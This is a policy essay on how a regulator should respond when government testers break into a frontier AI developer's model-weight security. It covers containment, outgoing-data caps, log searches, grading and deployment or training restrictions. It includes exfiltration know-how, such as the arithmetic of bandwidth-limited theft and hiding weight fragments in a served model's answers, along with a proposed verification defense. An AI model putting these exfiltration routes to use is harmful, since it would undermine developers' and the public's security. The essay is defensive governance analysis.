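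Experts disagree about which measures work, so a developer may install every measure listed for a security level and still not reach it. A mock attack can expose a shortfall that a checklist would miss.

### Containment

The testers should explain how they got in before the end of the day, instead of saving it for a written report. They should also have copied a dummy file rather than the weights, because a copy of the weights on a government computer would need protection too.

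The developer then closes the route, for example by disconnecting a server or cancelling an account. It also has to look for other ways in that an earlier intruder could have left behind, such as a second account.

Next, the developer reduces the number of copies of the weights. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate theft route, and they are easy to create in ordinary research. According to *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers still keep weights on laptops. Before wiping such a laptop, the developer should save the laptop's logs, which it will need to check for earlier thefts.

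Fewer people should be able to reach the copies that remain. For its security level 3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own programs on them through a connection that limits how much data can leave. Some experts wanted the number of people with any access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

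Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, a server holding a 1-terabyte model can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so a thief would get 3.5 gigabytes in a year, or 0.35% of the model. A much looser limit in another example gives each of 50 researchers 1 gigabyte a month, so an attacker who controlled every account could remove the whole terabyte in 20 months. If the developer stored each weight as 16 bits and the attacker compressed it to 4, which usually preserves decent performance, the theft would take five months. After a failed test, the developer should therefore cap the total amount of data that all accounts together can send out.

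Some of the experts called these limits extremely useful, while others said the limits would badly disrupt legitimate work. But researchers may tolerate a limit that lasts two weeks even if they would reject it as a permanent rule.

A public service cannot work under a tight cap on outgoing data, because customers need the model's answers. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would have chosen the same words with the same random settings. The researchers estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model undetected from about one day to more than 200 days. They tested the method on fairly small models, with up to 30 billion weights, and it covers only theft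 through the answers.

### Equivalent protection

The NRC requires temporary measures to protect a plant as well as the failed equipment did. Under that standard, a developer whose server had been open from the start would not have to do anything. A better model is the plant's broader duty to be able to defeat the design basis threat at all times. The developer's temporary measures should stop the category of attacker that the model's protection ought to withstand, regardless of how strong the earlier protection was.

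Speed also affects what counts as equivalent. A guard can replace a camera because attackers take time to cross open ground, but an analyst watching an alarm screen may be no replacement for a blocked connection, because a thief could finish before the analyst reacts. Only an automatic block would help in the example Rinberg and colleagues give, where 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time.

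The government can check the temporary measures with little effort. Repeating a mock attack on a nuclear plant takes an adversary force and a second set of guards, but testers can often retry the same route to the model weights the next morning.

### Whether a thief has already used the route

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. The developer therefore has to find out whether anyone exploited the weakness before the testers did. It should establish when the weakness appeared, then search the records since that date for unusual access, large transfers and unexplained copies.

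The search's reliability depends on the records. An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence, so RAND recommends logs that nobody can alter from RAND security level 2 upwards. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 5% chance that someone has stolen the weights. If a search that would uncover a theft 80% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%. If the logs are so patchy that the search would uncover a theft only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 4%. The regulator should treat a search of such patchy logs that finds nothing like an indeterminate exercise and leave the question of theft open.

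The public record is weak evidence that model weights are secure. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French developer Mistral in 2024. People learned of Meta's leak because the model appeared online. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the most capable attackers usually go undiscovered for years.

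Government agencies should search their own intelligence for signs that the model has been stolen, because developers do not have access to classified information about threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out this lack of access. An intercepted message might reveal a theft that does not appear in the developer's logs.

If the search finds a theft, repairs and restrictions cannot undo it. Repairs are still worthwhile because the first thief may keep the weights private, and someone else could try to steal them. But the priority shifts to protecting the people the stolen model could harm. For example, if the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find them first and warn the affected companies. Withdrawing the public service after a theft would take the model away from defenders while the thief kept using it.

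### Grading the failure

A grade should determine how fast and how firmly the government acts. The NRC's automatic Green was a poor guide to this, because it took no account of how a plant had lost. For model weights, the regulator could take four steps:

1. Before the test, decide which RAND security level the model requires, based on its most dangerous capability.
2. Compare that level with the category of attacker the testers imitated. If they succeeded only by using methods from a higher category, the developer repairs the weakness but receives no grade.
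3. Otherwise, ask whether the testers could have taken a usable copy before the developer stopped them. If not, the grade is low.
4. If they could have, the grade is moderate when they needed methods from the category that the model should withstand, and high when a weaker category's methods were enough.

These steps avoid the averaging in the NRC's baseline process. Under them, a quick alarm lowers the grade only if it would have prevented the theft.

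The required security level is open to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the reasoning in Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends RAND security level 2 for a model that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company argues that the groups that would gain most from such help are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That is true of direct theft, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them for those groups to download, so a regulator could reasonably require a higher level. Nevo adds that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, so the regulator should review the required level regularly.

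Step 3 depends on what the testers reached. A thief does not need the whole file, because a compressed copy can still perform well and a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the stored size. For a 1-terabyte model, a thief with 100 gigabytes would count as having a usable copy, but one with the whole encrypted file and no key would not.

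The testers may also find research code or descriptions of training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such knowledge cannot be isolated in one place as weights can, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation may pass some of it on. The regulator should record these findings separately, since securing the weights does not protect the methods.

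Detection time matters only relative to the time a thief needs. Noticing an intrusion after six hours is good if copying the weights takes three weeks, but useless if it takes 20 minutes. A very slow theft may fail even if no alarm goes off, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it, as Rinberg and colleagues point out.

### Two failed tests

Both of these invented cases involve a 1-terabyte model that requires RAND security level 4.

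In the first, the testers use only the methods of a category 2 attacker. They find a forgotten backup of the weights on a research server that has missed several software updates, with the decryption key in the same folder. They copy a dummy file of the same size at 20 megabytes a second, which takes about 14 hours. The developer notices nine days later. The grade is high because a fairly ordinary hacker could have taken the full weights. The server had also been exposed for seven months, and its logs go back only 30 days, so nobody can rule out an earlier theft.

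In the second, the testers use everything available to a category 4 attacker, including a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They take over a researcher's account and can run programs on the weights, but the server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The developer cuts them off after six hours, when they have 2.4 megabytes. At that rate, collecting 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 years. The grade is low, and the developer should fix the flaw and carry on.

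A newspaper could report both tests as "government hackers reach AI company's weights". A rule that imposed the same restriction on both developers would punish the second even though its defence worked.

Developers will sometimes complain that a test was unrealistic, as officials did after Livermore's guards lost. Step 2 covers complaints that the attackers were too strong. Complaints that the testers had inside knowledge are weaker, because RAND security level 3 already includes dishonest employees, and RAND recommends giving testers access to a system's design and code. Authorised testers also work under limits that real thieves ignore. They can't threaten an employee's family, and they are unlikely to spend years getting a trained agent hired. The regulator should declare a test void if something artificial decided the result, for example if staff had switched off an alarm to accommodate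 the testers.

### What each restriction would protect

Containment may not be enough after a failure graded as severe. The government could then restrict public deployment, internal use, new copies or further training. Each measure blocks different routes to the weights, so the choice should depend on how the testers got in.

| Restriction | Routes it can close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
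| End public deployment | Public-facing servers, weights hidden in answers | Stored weights, research copies, dishonest employees |
| Suspend internal use | Employees' and AI agents' access to the running model | Stored weights, the public service |
| Freeze new copies | New copies in poorly protected places | Every existing copy |
| Halt further training | Training machines, theft of a more capable version | All existing weights |

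Ending public deployment closes the theft routes that run through customers' requests. It also stops distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six companies based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. But distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without copying its weights, so a failed theft test is not in itself a reason to act against distillation.

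Ending public deployment reduces the number of copies only if the developer deletes the deployed copies, including any that customers run on their own premises, and even then the stored weights remain exposed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models, which the public never uses. In the case of the forgotten backup, ending public deployment would have cost the developer its income from the model and left the backup in place.

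**Internal use.** Suspending internal use is useful if the testers got in through an employee's account or an AI agent that had too much access. The developer can then take research copies offline as well. But a complete ban could slow the repair if its engineers rely on the model to write code. A narrower rule would let them send questions to the model through a monitored connection but not run their own programs on the weights. Anyone who needed more access could use a room with no outside connections and no electronic devices allowed in or out, another option that RAND describes.

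A freeze on new copies of the weights is the least disruptive restriction and often the most useful. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a month, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 2% with 20 copies and about 0.4% with four. Containment reduces the number of copies, and the freeze keeps it from growing. The developer should still be allowed to move weights to a safer place, provided it then deletes the old copy. After the freeze ends, several people, including a senior executive, should approve each new copy, as RAND recommends.

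Further training makes a model more capable and therefore more damaging to lose, and each intermediate version the developer saves is another file to protect. Pausing training after a failed test keeps these risks from growing, but it protects existing weights only if the developer uses the pause to lock them away, as Y-12 did when it moved its uranium into vaults. A pause makes most sense if the testers got in through the training machines, or if the finished model would require a higher RAND security level than the developer can provide.

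The objection about foreign competitors is also strongest against a training halt, because competitors would carry on training. But a month's pause gives a competitor only a month. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a theft of the model could erase years of technological advantage. The objection is a good reason to start with a freeze on copies and tighter access, which cause little delay, and to halt training only when those measures would not be enough.

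Domestic competition creates a similar problem because a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that does not. A later RAND study of how the US government might promote better security weighs competitive pressures against companies' voluntary commitments. Google DeepMind also insists in its framework that the whole field adopt RAND security level 4 for models that reach its first threshold for automating AI research. The government should therefore test all the leading developers to the same standard. A joint pause would further reduce the competitive disadvantage, and R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Anthropic asked leading developers to consider one in June 2026. Foreign developers would still have to agree to it.

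### Whether a restriction is worth its cost

A simple test can help to decide. Let *p₀* be the chance of theft in a month without the restriction, *p₁* the chance with it, *L* the loss if the theft happens and *C* the monthly cost of the restriction. The restriction is worth imposing if:

(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose the restriction costs $500 million a month. If it cuts the chance of theft from 1% to 0.2%, a fall of 0.8 percentage points, it is worth its cost only if the loss from a theft would exceed $500 million ÷ 0.008, or $62.5 billion. If it cuts the chance from 4% to 0.2%, the loss has to exceed only about $13.2 billion.

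A restriction should be credited only with the reduction in theft risk that it causes itself. Suppose the monthly chance of theft is 4% on the day of the test, and containment alone lowers it to 1%. If a restriction then lowers it to 0.2%, the restriction has to pass the $62.5 billion test, not the $13.2 billion one. A regulator that credited the restriction with the whole improvement would shut down too much. Good containment therefore weakens the case for a restriction, which also gives the developer a reason to put containment in place quickly.

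Cheap restrictions are much easier to justify. If freezing new copies of the weights costs $5 million a month and lowers the chance of theft by 0.3 percentage points, the freeze is worthwhile when a theft would cost more than about $1.7 billion.

The loss from a theft is the hardest number to estimate. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities*, so the cost of replacing the model could not justify a restriction that costs $500 million a month. The restriction would have to be justified by the harm a thief could do with the model or the advantage a rival could gain from it. The public would bear most of that harm, while the developer bears most of the cost of the restriction. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore impose too few restrictions on itself. Regulators would impose too many if they ignored the developer's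 costs.

The probabilities are also guesses, because a successful test attack proves that a route exists but not how many thieves are looking for it. If the $500 million restriction could lower the probability of theft by anywhere from 0.2 to 4 percentage points, the loss from a theft needed to justify it ranges from $250 billion down to $12.5 billion. With a range that wide, the formula can rule out bad ideas and rank the options, but it can't settle close cases.

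It also leaves out several effects:

- A theft is irreversible, but the government can lift a restriction next month. That favours caution while the facts are unclear.
- A restriction takes the model away from people who use it for medicine or defence, and its cost to them may not appear in the developer's accounts.
- Rivals may gain a lasting lead from a short interruption, so the monthly cost may rise with time.
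- If a developer expects a costly restriction after a failed test, it has more reason to resist difficult tests.

The formula also treats the loss as fixed, although developers release new models often and a stolen one may soon be out of date. If the loss starts at $100 billion and halves every three months, a restriction that is worthwhile only for losses of at least $62.5 billion stops being worthwhile after about two months. This is a good argument for short restrictions and for measures that slow a thief down. It applies less to dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays just as useful to that person when a better one appears, and the danger declines only as society's defences improve.

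### Lifting a restriction

Each restriction should end when the reason for it has gone:

- **New copies** can resume once the developer has accounted for every existing copy and moved it to an approved place.
- **Internal use** can resume once the testers have tried and failed to extract a usable copy through the connections that employees use.
- **Public deployment** can resume once the serving machines have withstood the original attack and a new one from the same category.
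- **Training** can resume once the developer can protect the model it is about to create, as well as the one it has.

Passing one test is weak evidence that the whole defence works, so the testers should also test individual parts, such as the limits on outgoing data, many times. Someone outside the company should make the decision, as NNSA did at Y-12.

The government should not wait for the permanent repair if the temporary protection already meets the standard. Some RAND security level 5 measures could take years to build, and a developer that had to finish them first would in effect face a permanent ban.

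Time limits would also put pressure on the government. An emergency restriction could last 14 days, with extensions of up to 30 days each if the regulator gives written reasons. When the developer says it is ready, the testers should return within a week. If they don't, the restriction should lapse unless the regulator can show that the route is still open.

### Appeal and government leverage

A developer should be able to challenge both the test result and the restriction, but it should comply in the meantime, as a licensee must under an immediately effective NRC order. A small panel with security clearances could hear the case within ten days. It would need technical experts, because the dispute may depend on whether an alarm would have stopped a particular transfer in time.

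A quick appeal is especially important because the government also wants to use these models, and an official who wants priority access could benefit from a failed security test. Defense One (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was seeking access to them, possibly through a company's service or a version run inside a government environment. In the spring of 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos preview to 70 more organisations. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House was concerned about national security, but also about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well as its existing users.

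The testers also learn how to break into the company. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically. The NSA has the skills to imitate a category 4 attacker, but it wants the models of the companies it would be testing.

Several rules would reduce the risk. The testing team should have no part in buying models or negotiating access to them. The regulator should publish its grading steps in advance, impose only restrictions that address the route the testers used, and never accept access to a model in exchange for lifting a restriction. The testers should hand over every flaw they find and keep none for later use. Outsiders could not easily check whether the testers followed that last rule, so an inspector general or a legislative committee would have to.

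### Repeated failure

A second failure is worse if the testers used the same route as before, because the developer either never fixed the weakness or made a fix that did not work. If the testers found a new route, they may simply have searched harder.

The response could escalate like this:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| First high grade | Containment, a fixed date for the repair, and any restriction that passes the cost test |
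| Same route again, or a second high grade within a year | An outside monitor who must approve new copies and changes in access |
| Third high grade | No training of models that need a higher RAND security level than the developer has demonstrated, and storage of existing weights with an independent custodian |

Handing the weights to a custodian would resemble removing plutonium from Livermore, but could take days instead of years. The developer could still run the model on the custodian's machines under supervision. The developer would have to delete its own copies, and nobody could be completely certain it had found them all.

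The government could also withhold contracts from developers that fail the test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to do this to developers whose models fail a federal security review, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. That review would cover what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than how well its weights are protected. Withholding contracts would have little effect on a developer that sells mostly to the public, and it would give officials more of the leverage that developers already fear.

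Regulators should fine developers for missing repair deadlines or filing false reports, not for failing a test. A developer that finds the forgotten backup itself and reports it should only have to fix the problem. One that hides the backup from the testers should start at the second row of the table.
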